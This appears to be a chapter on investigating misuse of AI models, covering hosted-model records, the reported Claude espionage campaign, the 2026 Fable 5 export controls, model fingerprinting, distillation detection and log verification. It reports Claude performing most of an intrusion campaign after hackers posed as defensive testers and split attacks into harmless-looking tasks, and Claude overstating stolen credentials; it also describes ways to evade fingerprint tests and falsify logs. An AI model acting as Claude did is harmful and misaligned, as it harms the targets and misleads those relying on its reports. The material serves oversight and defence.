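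A narrower tool would address part of this objection. The timing method needs only the chip's identity and the delay in its reply, so a supplier could leave out the other readings and publish the code for anyone to check. Deciding who runs the landmark server is harder. A host government might trust the system only if it ran the server itself, but it could then report any delay it liked, and the supplier would again have to trust the recipient.

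## Investigating misuse of AI models served from the supplier's own computers

The delay in a chip's reply shows roughly where the chip is, but not what its user is computing. A supplier that hosts an AI model for its users can learn much more about how they use it, because every request runs on the supplier's own machines. It can also stop the service without sending anyone abroad.

A company that hosts an AI model can start searching its own records on the day it hears an accusation of misuse, whereas Norway never got to see Dimona's log of heavy water refills. But the company can find only what it decided to record, perhaps years earlier.

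| Record | What it can show | Common weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bills and usage figures | How much a customer used, and when | They don't show the purpose |
| Names, payment cards and network addresses | Who may be behind an account | The user may have given false details or bought access through a reseller |
| Prompts (users' requests) and the model's answers | What the user wanted and what the model did | The supplier may delete them within weeks or never keep them |
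| Warnings from automatic safety filters | Which requests looked dangerous | Most warnings may concern innocent users |

### Preserving the records and finding the user

The supplier should first stop automatic deletion for the accounts under investigation and copy whatever data still exists. If the customer also stores files on the supplier's computers, the supplier can copy those too and keep the copy sealed until someone decides who may read it. It should do this before asking the customer any questions, because a customer who knows about the inquiry can delete or move its files.

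Investigators may find few records left to preserve. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it requires customer data for its Fable 5 model to be retained for 30 days, and that this has "real costs" with customers. Suppose a newspaper reports misuse that began 18 months earlier. Thirty days of prompts would cover only about the last 5% of that period, when a user who had heard about the coming article would have been most careful. Some business customers have contracts under which the supplier keeps no prompts at all, so an investigator would have only bills and account details.

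Customers with trade secrets or patients' records have good reason to resist longer retention of prompts, because thieves could steal them and courts could order the supplier to hand them over. A supplier could keep only the prompts that its safety filters flag, but then it would have no record of any misuse that the filters missed.

The investigator next has to work out which accounts belong together and who uses them. Several accounts may share a payment card, a network address, working hours or an oddly worded set of instructions. Any one match can be innocent, since thousands of people at a university may share a network address, so several matches are much stronger evidence than one. A careful user can avoid most of these matches with false papers and separate cards.

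Misuse is harder to investigate when users reach a model through a reseller. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft among the places where customers can use the model, and other companies build their own products on such models. The developer may see thousands of users as one large account, and it then has to ask the reseller for names and logs.

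The US government has the same difficulty with foreign data centres. Under its November 2026 rule on renting out American chips, it expects exporters to obtain and keep records of a data centre's checks on its customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the exporter knew about the forbidden use. A model developer has no such rule to cite when a reseller refuses to provide information.

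### Deciding what the user was doing

A request to find the security holes in a program may come from its owner or from a thief. Investigators usually have to read a whole series of requests to tell the difference, and sometimes they can't read any. If a customer encrypts its stored files and holds the only key, the supplier can see how large they are but not what they contain. Prompts are harder to hide because the model normally has to process them unencrypted, although specialised hardware can keep them encrypted everywhere outside the processor.

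Automatic filters narrow the search, but they produce many false alarms. In an invented example, a state's hackers hold 100 of a supplier's million accounts, and a filter flags 99% of the hackers and 0.1% of everyone else. It will flag 99 hackers and about 1,000 innocent customers, so only about one flagged account in eleven belongs to a hacker. Anthropic deliberately accepts more false alarms for Fable 5, setting its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless so that they miss fewer dangerous ones. This setting is sensible for a filter that refuses requests, but it means that someone has to read the flagged sessions before accusing a customer.

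### Suspending, notifying and restoring

Suspending an account at once stops the harm but alerts the user, who may open new accounts or go to a competitor. Watching the account for another week may reveal the rest of the user's group, but the victims continue to be harmed in the meantime. Watching is easier to justify when the harm is slow or reversible. The supplier can also restrict the account, for example by sending risky requests to a weaker model, as Anthropic does with requests that Fable 5's filters block.

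The people harmed need to know quickly, and the supplier can warn them only if its records show who they are. Governments also expect to be told. In June 2026 Anthropic promised to investigate significant misuse patterns and notify the "appropriate government counterparts" in the United States. Foreign customers may not welcome this, since a supplier's home government can have its own interest in the case. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) raises the opposite worry, that private companies have become gatekeepers for strategic technology while their commercial incentives may conflict with the public's. A company that finds misuse by a large customer has a commercial reason not to report it.

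Before restoring service, the supplier should know who used the account and have an explanation that fits the logs. A new promise from the customer is no more reliable than the old one unless something else has changed, such as better identity checks or longer log retention. The supplier can restore low-risk services first and monitor how the customer uses them. These measures work only if the customer still needs the supplier.

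### An espionage campaign in Anthropic's logs

Anthropic took most of these steps in September 2025 and published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. After noticing suspicious activity, its staff spent ten days mapping the operation. They banned accounts as they found them, warned affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. They attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group sponsored by the Chinese state.

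The group had used Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run programs, against about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80–90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each attack. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second.

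The hackers had told Claude that it was working for a cybersecurity firm on defensive tests. They also split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, so someone reading one request at a time could easily have missed the attack.

The logs also contained errors. Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, or secrets that were already public. A log entry about a successful theft was therefore only Claude's claim, and somebody had to check it with the target.

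Ten days is very fast compared with the nuclear cases. The supplier's control of the evidence greatly helps its own investigators, but it makes their findings hard for anyone else to check. Anthropic did not name the targets or publish the technical evidence for its attribution, so outsiders have to take its word that the Chinese state was involved.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft also held the records in its case but decided not to look at the most important ones. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, the magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's signals intelligence unit, had been using Microsoft's Azure cloud to store and analyse Palestinians' phone calls.

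TRT World's *Microsoft disables Israeli defence ministry's use of its cloud, AI services* summarises the allegations. Unit 8200's commander met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, in 2021, after which the unit got a segregated area of Azure. Microsoft employees worked with Israeli military contractors on the security of that area. From 2022 the system stored millions of calls a day, and intelligence sources said the calls had helped guide air strikes and had been used for blackmail and detentions. Microsoft says Nadella did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

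Three months before these reports, Microsoft announced that a review had found no evidence of anyone using its cloud or AI technology to harm people in Gaza, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft ousts its Israel chief*. After the reports, Microsoft began another review and hired the law firm Covington & Burling.

The investigators worked from Microsoft's own business records. The company's president, Brad Smith, said these included financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages. Neither Microsoft nor Covington looked at what the Israeli military had stored, because Microsoft said customer privacy ruled this out.

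The business records supported parts of the story, showing that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and Microsoft's AI services. On 25 September, seven weeks after the reports, Microsoft disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by one unit of the ministry. Smith said the company does not provide technology "to facilitate mass surveillance of civilians".

Usage figures can make an accusation more plausible without settling it. Leaked Microsoft documents reportedly mentioned 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data stored in the Netherlands, but it is not clear how much of it belonged to Unit 8200. An hour of sound recorded at 128 kilobits per second takes up 57.6 megabytes, so 11,500 terabytes could hold about 200 million hours of calls, or about 5 million hours of video at 5 megabits per second. An army might have either, and nobody can tell which from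 the number of terabytes.

Covington's final findings, in June 2026, matched the interim ones, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026). Microsoft had therefore confirmed that the ministry used its services, but not what the files contained or whether anyone had used them to choose targets. The data's destination is also uncertain. The Guardian reported that the data seemed to have left the country after the August article, and that Unit 8200 had planned to move it to Amazon's cloud.

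Even the business records may have been incomplete. Alon Haimovich, the head of Microsoft Israel, left in May 2026. The Israeli newspaper Globes reported that Microsoft had examined whether its Israeli subsidiary was open enough with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. If the subsidiary was not, some of the people writing the emails had a reason to leave things out.

Microsoft's privacy argument deserves some weight. Hospitals and governments keep confidential files on Azure, and many would leave if a newspaper story were enough to make Microsoft read them. As a compromise, Microsoft could have asked the ministry to let an independent examiner look at a sample, and made restoring the services depend on the answer. It could also have tried to preserve a sealed copy in August. Instead, it announced stricter reviews of security customers and a new anonymous channel for employees'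 concerns, which may help it notice the next case sooner.

### The June 2026 controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can also order a supplier to cut off access. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. On 12 June, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either version without a licence. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

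The law firm HSF Kramer writes that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality.

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, with which the Commerce Department tells a single company that it needs a licence, without making a public rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in it:

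- Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security.
- Section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations allows Commerce to require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that a controlled item will go to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly, because the order also covered Canadians and Germans. Commerce also did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses it had in mind.

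Both sides agree that a reported jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, came before the order. Anthropic says Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem. Anthropic called the finding minor. In its tests, several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration.

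In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) calls this an incremental-risk argument, because it depends on what a model adds to the tools an enemy already has. The alternative is to control any model with a dangerous capability, on the ground that nobody can take a capability back once it has spread. The government has not said which test it applied. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the export control bureau BIS, told a House committee in July that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had contacted the White House, and said no interagency review had taken place or been necessary.

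There is much less evidence for a second explanation. Albergotti (2026), in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cited one person familiar with the matter, who said the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. It was unclear which group, how it had got in or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the controls. Later news stories repeated the suspicion without adding a second source.

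Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials worried Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too closely linked to China. The concern was reportedly about a South Korean telecommunications provider. A partner's links to China might justify checking its account, but they don't show that anyone in China used the model.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 American institutions, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. His letter did not mention Fable 5. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic had withdrawn the models, as Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time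 but also refused harmless coding requests more often.

### What the shutdown left unexamined

The order took effect within hours, but the shutdown could not take back answers that a foreign intelligence service might already have received from Mythos. To find out whether one had used it, someone would have had to search the logs, link the accounts and read what their users had asked. Anthropic's account of the following weeks describes tests of the reported jailbreak and the new filter, but no such search.

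A shutdown can make the search harder because a suspended user produces no new records while the old ones get closer to deletion. With 30-day retention, the logs from Fable 5's first day would have expired on 9 July, nine days after the controls ended, unless Anthropic had stopped the deletion.

The order was also far broader than the action that normally follows an investigation. An investigator who identifies the users responsible can ban a few accounts. The shutdown took Fable 5 away from everybody, and officials in allied countries complained about depending on decisions in Washington. Shutting down a model before investigating can still be right if the danger is serious and the logs will take weeks to read, but somebody has to read them afterwards.

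R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints, because end-use monitoring follows serial numbers and inventories. This is a good objection to controls on downloadable files, but a weaker one for hosted models, because every request must pass through a server that the supplier or its reseller controls.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

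Whether hosted access counts as an export affects who can insist on an investigation. If it does, the Commerce Department can attach conditions to a licence, such as keeping logs, and punish a company that breaks them. If it does not, the right to investigate comes mainly from the supplier's contract with the customer, and the supplier may prefer not to use it.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes three things that the government might be trying to control.

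| Possible export | Whom a control would reach | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who handle them | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Particular answers, such as attack code | Foreign users who get those answers | The June letter named whole models, not kinds of answer |
| Any use of the running model | Every foreign user | BIS has long advised that remote use of software is not an export |

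American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreign engineer a model's weights would probably count as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a prompt does not, because the user never sees the model's weights, design or source code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology.

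Commerce could reply that access lets users copy much of what a model can do by distilling it, which means training another model on its answers to a huge number of questions. The danger is real, but the argument fits the regulations poorly. They exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from these "deemed" exports, even though a skilled programmer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

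BIS's earlier advice also counts against Commerce. Mayer Brown points to three published opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which say that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate such use, but the bill has not become law (Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026)). Although legislatures sometimes pass laws to confirm existing powers, WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had itself pressed for the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the authority.

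The Commerce Department probably has a better case for controlling particular answers. The law defines technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and working attack code might qualify. This would support a filter on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on foreigners using the model for harmless tasks, such as translating a letter.

No court has ruled on any of this. Anthropic complied without suing. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

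The November 2026 rule doesn't settle the question either, because it applies to chips, not models. It also removed the control on model weights that the Biden administration had introduced. Holland & Knight points out that the rule can apply when a foreign data centre rents computing power to a company that then provides models to Chinese customers. A large enough service of this kind would need a licence for its chips. But if an American company offered those customers the same model from a data centre in Virginia, the rule would not apply, because the chips would never have left the country.

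## Investigating AI models installed abroad

Anthropic could stop the espionage campaign of September 2025 by banning accounts, because the hackers were running Claude on Anthropic's computers. If the hackers had held a copy of the weights, Anthropic would have had no accounts to ban and no logs to read. When a customer runs a model on its own machines, the supplier is in much the same position as Norway was with Dimona, because the customer holds both the model and any record of what the model did.

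Norway did at least recover 10.5 tonnes of heavy water, which no Israeli reactor could then use. Recovering a disk of model weights does not prevent further use in the same way, because the customer can easily keep a perfect copy. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 15 gigabytes, and one ten times larger fits on a portable drive. Watching a customer wipe every disk in the building would not show an inspector whether somebody had carried out a copy the year before.

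Deleting a model's weights gives more assurance if they could never have left the data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and then monitoring the centre closely. An inspector with an unbroken record of such a site could reasonably accept a deletion there. But these protections have to be in place before delivery, and they don't help with open-weight models, because the customer can download a new copy after deleting the old one.

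### Working out which model it is

An investigator may find a chatbot on a ministry's website, or a file on a server, and the owner may say it is home-made. The owner has probably changed the original model in some way. They may have fine-tuned it by training it further on a smaller set of examples, or compressed it by storing each weight less precisely (quantization) or removing parts (pruning). They may also have merged it with other models by averaging their weights, or distilled it into a new model.

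| Method | What the investigator needs | After fine-tuning | After compression | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact file matching | The file | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Comparison of weights | The file | Usually works | Usually works after quantization, less reliably after pruning | Fails |
| Statistical tests on outputs | Answers, and often the probabilities behind them | Varies by test | Varies by test | Works in some conditions |
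| Implanted fingerprint | Answers, and a secret planted before delivery | The best recent ones work | The best recent ones work | At least one works |

Exact matching uses a hash, a short number that a computer calculates from an entire file. If two files have the same hash, they are identical for all practical purposes. But changing a single weight, or just saving the model in another format, gives a completely different hash. The check takes minutes and is worth doing first, though a mismatch doesn't show that the models are unrelated.

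Comparing the weights themselves is much more robust. Training starts from random numbers, so two models of the same design that different teams train separately end up with almost unrelated weights. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only a little. An investigator can therefore treat each model as a long list of numbers, *a* and *b*, and calculate how closely the lists line up:

similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (√(a₁² + a₂² + …) × √(b₁² + b₂² + …))

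Identical lists score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a free tool that makes this and other comparisons from a sample of each file. A heavily quantized copy of Mistral-7B, an open-weight French model, scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on real models, the tool identified the right parent for all 13 derived models and made no false matches in 107 comparisons.

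The simple comparison fails if the owner changes the model enough. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared descendants of Meta's Llama 2 with the original. A model with 5 million tokens (pieces of words) of further training scored 0.998, but one with 700 billion scored 0.51. Versions that developers had pruned to less than half the size scored below 0.03. An owner who wants to hide the model's origin can use an even easier method and reorder its internal units. This changes none of its answers, but it cut the score of one Llama model to 0.04.

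Tang and colleagues' own test instead follows how a model's internal state changes from layer to layer as it reads a set of questions. It matched all 98 related pairs and none of 672 unrelated ones, and reordering hardly affected it. When they retrained models to evade the test, the models escaped detection on the questions the attacker had used but not on a set the owner had kept private, so an inspector should never leave the test questions behind.

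Three older tests, which compare the internal states directly, wrongly matched 100%, 98% and 71% of the unrelated pairs at the same threshold. A statistical error caused part of this. With 200 questions and 8,192 numbers per state, the usual measure gave two sets of random numbers a similarity of 0.976. A correction lowered that to 0.001, but the tests still couldn't separate all the real models, because models that learn from similar text come to resemble each other. For example, one of Alibaba's Qwen models looked more like a separately trained Qwen model than like its own fine-tuned version.

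In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) found a related weakness in earlier methods of comparing weights, which could not reliably distinguish independently developed models from different-sized models in one company's series. Their measure, based on the overall size of the weights in each layer, did better on more than 110 pairs of models.

For a legal dispute, the most useful result is probably a p-value, the chance of seeing a resemblance at least this strong if the models had started from separate random numbers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) describes how to calculate exact p-values, given some assumptions about the training. The tests found every related pair among 210 pairs of open-weight models. A second version resists deliberate attempts to disguise a model's origin, but its p-values are not exact.

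A dispute between two Chinese companies' models shows why others must be able to check the method. In July 2025 an anonymous group published a correlation of 0.927 between Huawei's Pangu Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Huawei denied copying the Qwen model. The figure was hard to interpret until people saw that unrelated models scored roughly 0.3 to 0.7 on the same measure. By then the analysis had disappeared from the internet, and no neutral party could rerun it. Bin Adil and Aamir conclude that a false accusation is the worst error such a tool can make, so their tool gives no verdict when the evidence is mixed. That standard is right for a public accusation, but a supplier that is only deciding whether to ask for an inspection can reasonably act on weaker evidence.

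### Recognising a model by its answers

A distilled model shares no weights with the model it learned from, so comparing files can't reveal the connection. The investigator has to look at behaviour instead. Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They collect answers from several possible "teachers" and measure how surprising each model finds them, meaning how low a probability it gives to the words:

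score for a teacher = earlier version's surprise − suspect's surprise

The teacher with the highest score is the best candidate. This method identified the right teacher for all 19 models the researchers distilled themselves and for seven public models distilled from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1. Training on 32 examples was enough to leave a detectable trace.

It is harder to establish that any distillation happened. When the researchers set their threshold using other students of the same teachers, 63 of 76 decisions were right. With unfamiliar teachers, only 46 were. When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the test matched 5 of the 19 models to a wrong one. The method also needs the suspect model's word probabilities, which may not be available for a chatbot on a website.

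Success in identifying DeepSeek-R1 fell to zero when the researchers used only its final answers, without its written reasoning. Customers of many commercial models see only a summary of the reasoning. A supplier has the full reasoning for its own model, but this may not help much, because a customer who saw only summaries will have trained on those.

Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some comparison models on a teacher model's reasoning and others without it, then used both groups to convert a suspect model's score into a p-value. The test identified every distilled model at a 2% false-match rate, but the study was preliminary and covered only one teacher and one kind of student.

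Suppliers can make detection easier by watermarking answers, which means slightly favouring certain words according to a secret key. A student model trained on enough of these answers picks up the same preference. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three watermarks all passed to students and remained easy to detect. According to *Watermark Basins* (2026), a customer can weaken the evidence by rewriting the answers before training on them or by fine-tuning the student afterwards. Testing the student on a different subject also weakens it. In *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), students that had never seen watermarked text triggered the test slightly more often than the intended 1%. It recommends testing such students as well before setting the threshold.

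A supplier can implant a fingerprint in a model before delivery by training it to answer certain secret questions in an unusual way, then later put those questions to a suspect model. Fine-tuning or merging often erases older fingerprints, which rely on a few odd replies. In *From Bits to Beliefs*, Hong, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead spread a code over 192 ordinary questions with two possible answers each. The answers form 24 groups of eight, and the code is still readable if 8 groups contain errors or 16 are missing. The code survived all the fine-tuning, merging, pruning and quantization they tried on three models. In the same tests, an older method's success rate on one model fell from 100% to zero after any of three rounds of fine-tuning.

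Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, hide the fingerprint in the way a model builds its concluding sentences on one subject, such as medicine. A distilled student inherited it even when only 5% of the training data concerned that subject. Their verification uses 100 questions. Ordinary models show the pattern in at most about 2.95% of answers, so about three matches could occur by chance. To keep the risk of a false accusation below 1 in 1,000, they set the threshold well above that:

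threshold = 100 × 0.0295 + √(100 ÷ 2 × ln 1,000) ≈ 21.5, rounded up to 22

A fingerprint can help a late inspection only if the supplier implanted it before the copy was exported. The supplier must also register the secret with a trusted third party before release. Otherwise, as Hong and colleagues point out, the supplier could choose a "secret" afterwards to fit any model's answers.

Even a perfect fingerprint match shows only that the installed model comes from the fingerprinted one. Just Security puts the number of models built on Meta's Llama series at 100,000 or more. Everyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the same file with the same fingerprint, so a match doesn't show who downloaded it or whether they broke a promise. A supplier of licensed copies can trace a match to a customer if it gave each customer a different fingerprint.

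### Two false matches in 200

Suppose an investigator tests 200 models found online, all unrelated to the supplier's. If the test wrongly matches 1% of unrelated models, it will produce two false matches on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%.

If one real copy is added, and the test is certain to detect it, the investigator has about three matches and cannot tell from the test which is real. Each has roughly a one-in-three chance of being the copy, even though the test is "99% accurate".

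A test that makes no false matches in a benchmark of 107 independent comparisons could still have a false-match rate as high as 2.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, testing 200 models would produce five or six false matches. The uncertainty is probably larger in practice, because benchmarks reuse the same few models in many pairs.

A second test of a different kind helps a great deal. If each test has a 1% error rate and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about the same model only 0.02 times in 200, on average. But the errors may not be independent, since two models trained on similar text could fool both tests. The best protection is to have a reason for suspicion before testing, such as a leaked document that names one system. A 1% error rate matters much less if the investigator tests only that system.

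### Finding out what the model did

Neutrons leave a permanent mark on a reactor's vessel, but a model's weights are the same whether the owner has run it once or a billion times. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so an investigator can often tell that somebody retrained the model. A white paper from NSPC Batten (2025), a policy centre, calls it "near impossible" to demonstrate end use from changes in code or weights. That may be slightly too pessimistic. A model that can suddenly discuss artillery procedures in detail was probably retrained for soldiers, though this wouldn't show that any soldier used it.

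The evidence of how a model was used is on the computers around it. SIPRI writes that enforcing controls on transfers of software and technology depends on specialised audits using digital forensics, and much the same skills would help here. Investigators can copy the disks and look for saved prompts, backups, login records and other programs that sent requests to the model. A program that sends it drone pictures, for example, would be hard to reconcile with a claim of office use. These methods are standard for seized computers, but investigators need access before the owner deletes the evidence.

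A tamper-evident log makes later cleaning harder. Each entry contains a hash of the one before:

hash of entry *k* = H(entry *k*, hash of entry *k* − 1)

Here H is the procedure that turns data into a hash. If the operator alters entry 50, its hash changes, and so does every later one. A supplier that receives the latest hash regularly, say once a day, can detect any rewriting of earlier entries without seeing the entries themselves. But if the supplier has received no hashes before the inspection, the operator can write an entirely new log the night before, with a valid chain of hashes.

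The chain also can't prevent an operator from making a false entry. An operator may record that the model summarised hospital notes when it was sorting intercepted messages. To check for this, inspectors can pick entries at random and run the same model again on the recorded inputs. If the output differs from the recorded output, either the entry is false or the computer didn't behave identically. Inspectors have to control for the second possibility, because chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently, which can change the output.

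If a fraction *f* of the logged jobs is falsified and inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of jobs falsified | 100 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 26% |

Re-running 300 randomly chosen jobs gives inspectors a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsified 1% of the log, however long the log is. In a log of a million jobs, 1% is 10,000 jobs, and an operator who falsified only 100 would have a 97% chance of passing the same inspection. These figures also assume that every re-run of a falsified job exposes the false entry. If only half do, 300 checks catch 1% falsification 78% of the time. The inspectors must choose the sample after the operator has handed over the log. Otherwise, the operator can make sure that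 the entries they will check are true.

### Jobs that nobody logged

Sampling tests only whether the log's entries are correct. A job that the operator never logged cannot appear in the sample, so inspectors could re-run every entry successfully and still miss it. To check that the log is complete, they need an account of all the chips and what each was doing.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates checking declared computing from searching for undeclared computing. The search involves accounting for the use of known data centres and looking for hidden ones. The accounting works like a material balance, with chip-hours in place of kilograms. For example, a data centre with 1,000 chips has 720,000 chip-hours available over 30 days. If verified jobs account for 680,000 of these and maintenance for another 20,000, the remaining 20,000 are unexplained.

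Whether the gap matters depends on what the customer promised. Training a large model can take millions of chip-hours, far more than the gap could hide. But a server with eight chips can run many existing models and uses only 5,760 chip-hours in a month, so the gap could conceal three such servers running nonstop. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that uses thousands of chips for months, to avoid intruding on smaller activities. A military unit that uses a finished model to sort targets could use far less computing than that.

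Inspectors can already visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras, provided they can get in. Scher and Thiergart regard this as feasible immediately. Checking the chips' locations can help show that none have left. But cameras don't show what the chips are computing, so inspectors need other tools for that.

| Tool | What it could show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Hash-chained logs | That nobody rewrote earlier entries | Exists |
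| Chip counts, seals and cameras | How many chips are present and whether any leave | Exists, with physical access |
| Interviews and protection for whistleblowers | Uses missing from the log | Exists, with uncertain results |
| Logs produced by the chips themselves | Which program ran on which model | Some security features exist, the full system is a proposal |
| Re-running jobs in a data centre both sides trust | Whether logged jobs are genuine | Proposal |
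| Devices that read traffic between chips | Whether the work matches the log | Proposal |
| Power meters with automated analysis | Whether the chips did more work than declared | Meters exist, reliable analysis is a proposal |

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of these technologies have yet to be built or tested against determined cheats. Re-running jobs also requires a secure data centre that neither side could use to steal the other's models or data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They thought a tamper-proof processor next to each chip, which could save snapshots of the chip's memory, might take less than two years to design and test.

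One simpler proposal is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast internal connections but an external connection just fast enough to send text answers, and too slow for the group to join a large training run. Inspectors wouldn't need to read any code. The limit could enforce a promise not to train large models, but it wouldn't stop misuse of a model that already works.

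People are probably the best source of information on small-scale use. A technician with a camera exposed the plutonium factory at Dimona, and whoever connects a model to a weapons system or maintains it could likewise report it. Baker and colleagues rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as relatively ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know about the use and how loyal those people are.

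A recipient would have good reason to worry about the more intrusive tools. Equipment that reads a data centre's internal traffic could expose trade secrets and patients' records, or serve as cover for spying, as inspection equipment did in Iraq. Baker and colleagues suggest limiting what inspectors can see and using equipment that both sides have examined. These measures would help, but a government that distrusts the supplier may still prefer to give up the model.

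### Chinese military researchers and Llama

In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had adapted an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama for military use. Some of them worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. Their paper that June described ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and answering military questions. They had fine-tuned it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, a fairly small set. No outsider established whether any army unit used it.

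Meta's terms prohibited use of its models for military purposes, warfare or espionage. The company said that any use by the Chinese army broke its policy. It also argued that one outdated American model mattered little, given how much China was investing in AI. Days later, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama. It could allow this because it had set the ban itself.

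The licence gave Meta some power over companies that wanted to keep doing business with it. Meta could end a customer's right to use the model, tell the customer to delete its copies and sue in California. A firm with American offices or investors would take that seriously. The terms were much weaker against a Chinese military institute, which did not need Meta's goodwill and had little reason to fear a Californian judgment. They also gave Meta no right to enter the institute or read its logs. Even if the institute had agreed to delete the model, it could have downloaded another copy.

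Export law was unlikely to help either, because of its exemption for public material. Meta didn't need a fingerprint to identify the model, because the researchers had named it in their paper. If they hadn't, an outsider would have needed access to ChatBIT to test it, and a match would have shown that it came from Llama but not how anyone had used it.

### What governments can still control after release

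By 2026, much of the American argument concerned Chinese models entering the United States. National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Chinese models handled about 61% of the text processed on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads. The article contrasts them with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which were switched off by an American letter in June. No such letter could switch off a model that customers had already downloaded.

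*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. The disagreement is mostly about whether such chokepoints exist and which are worth using.

Investigators could turn to hosting companies, because many customers rent access to a downloadable model from a cloud company instead of running it themselves. The cloud company can check who these customers are, keep logs and cut them off. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends that governments abandon export controls that don't achieve their aims and pay more attention to firms that provide access to models. Focusing on these firms would give an investigator some of the advantages of a supplier that hosts its own model. It would not have affected ChatBIT if the researchers ran it on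 their own computers.

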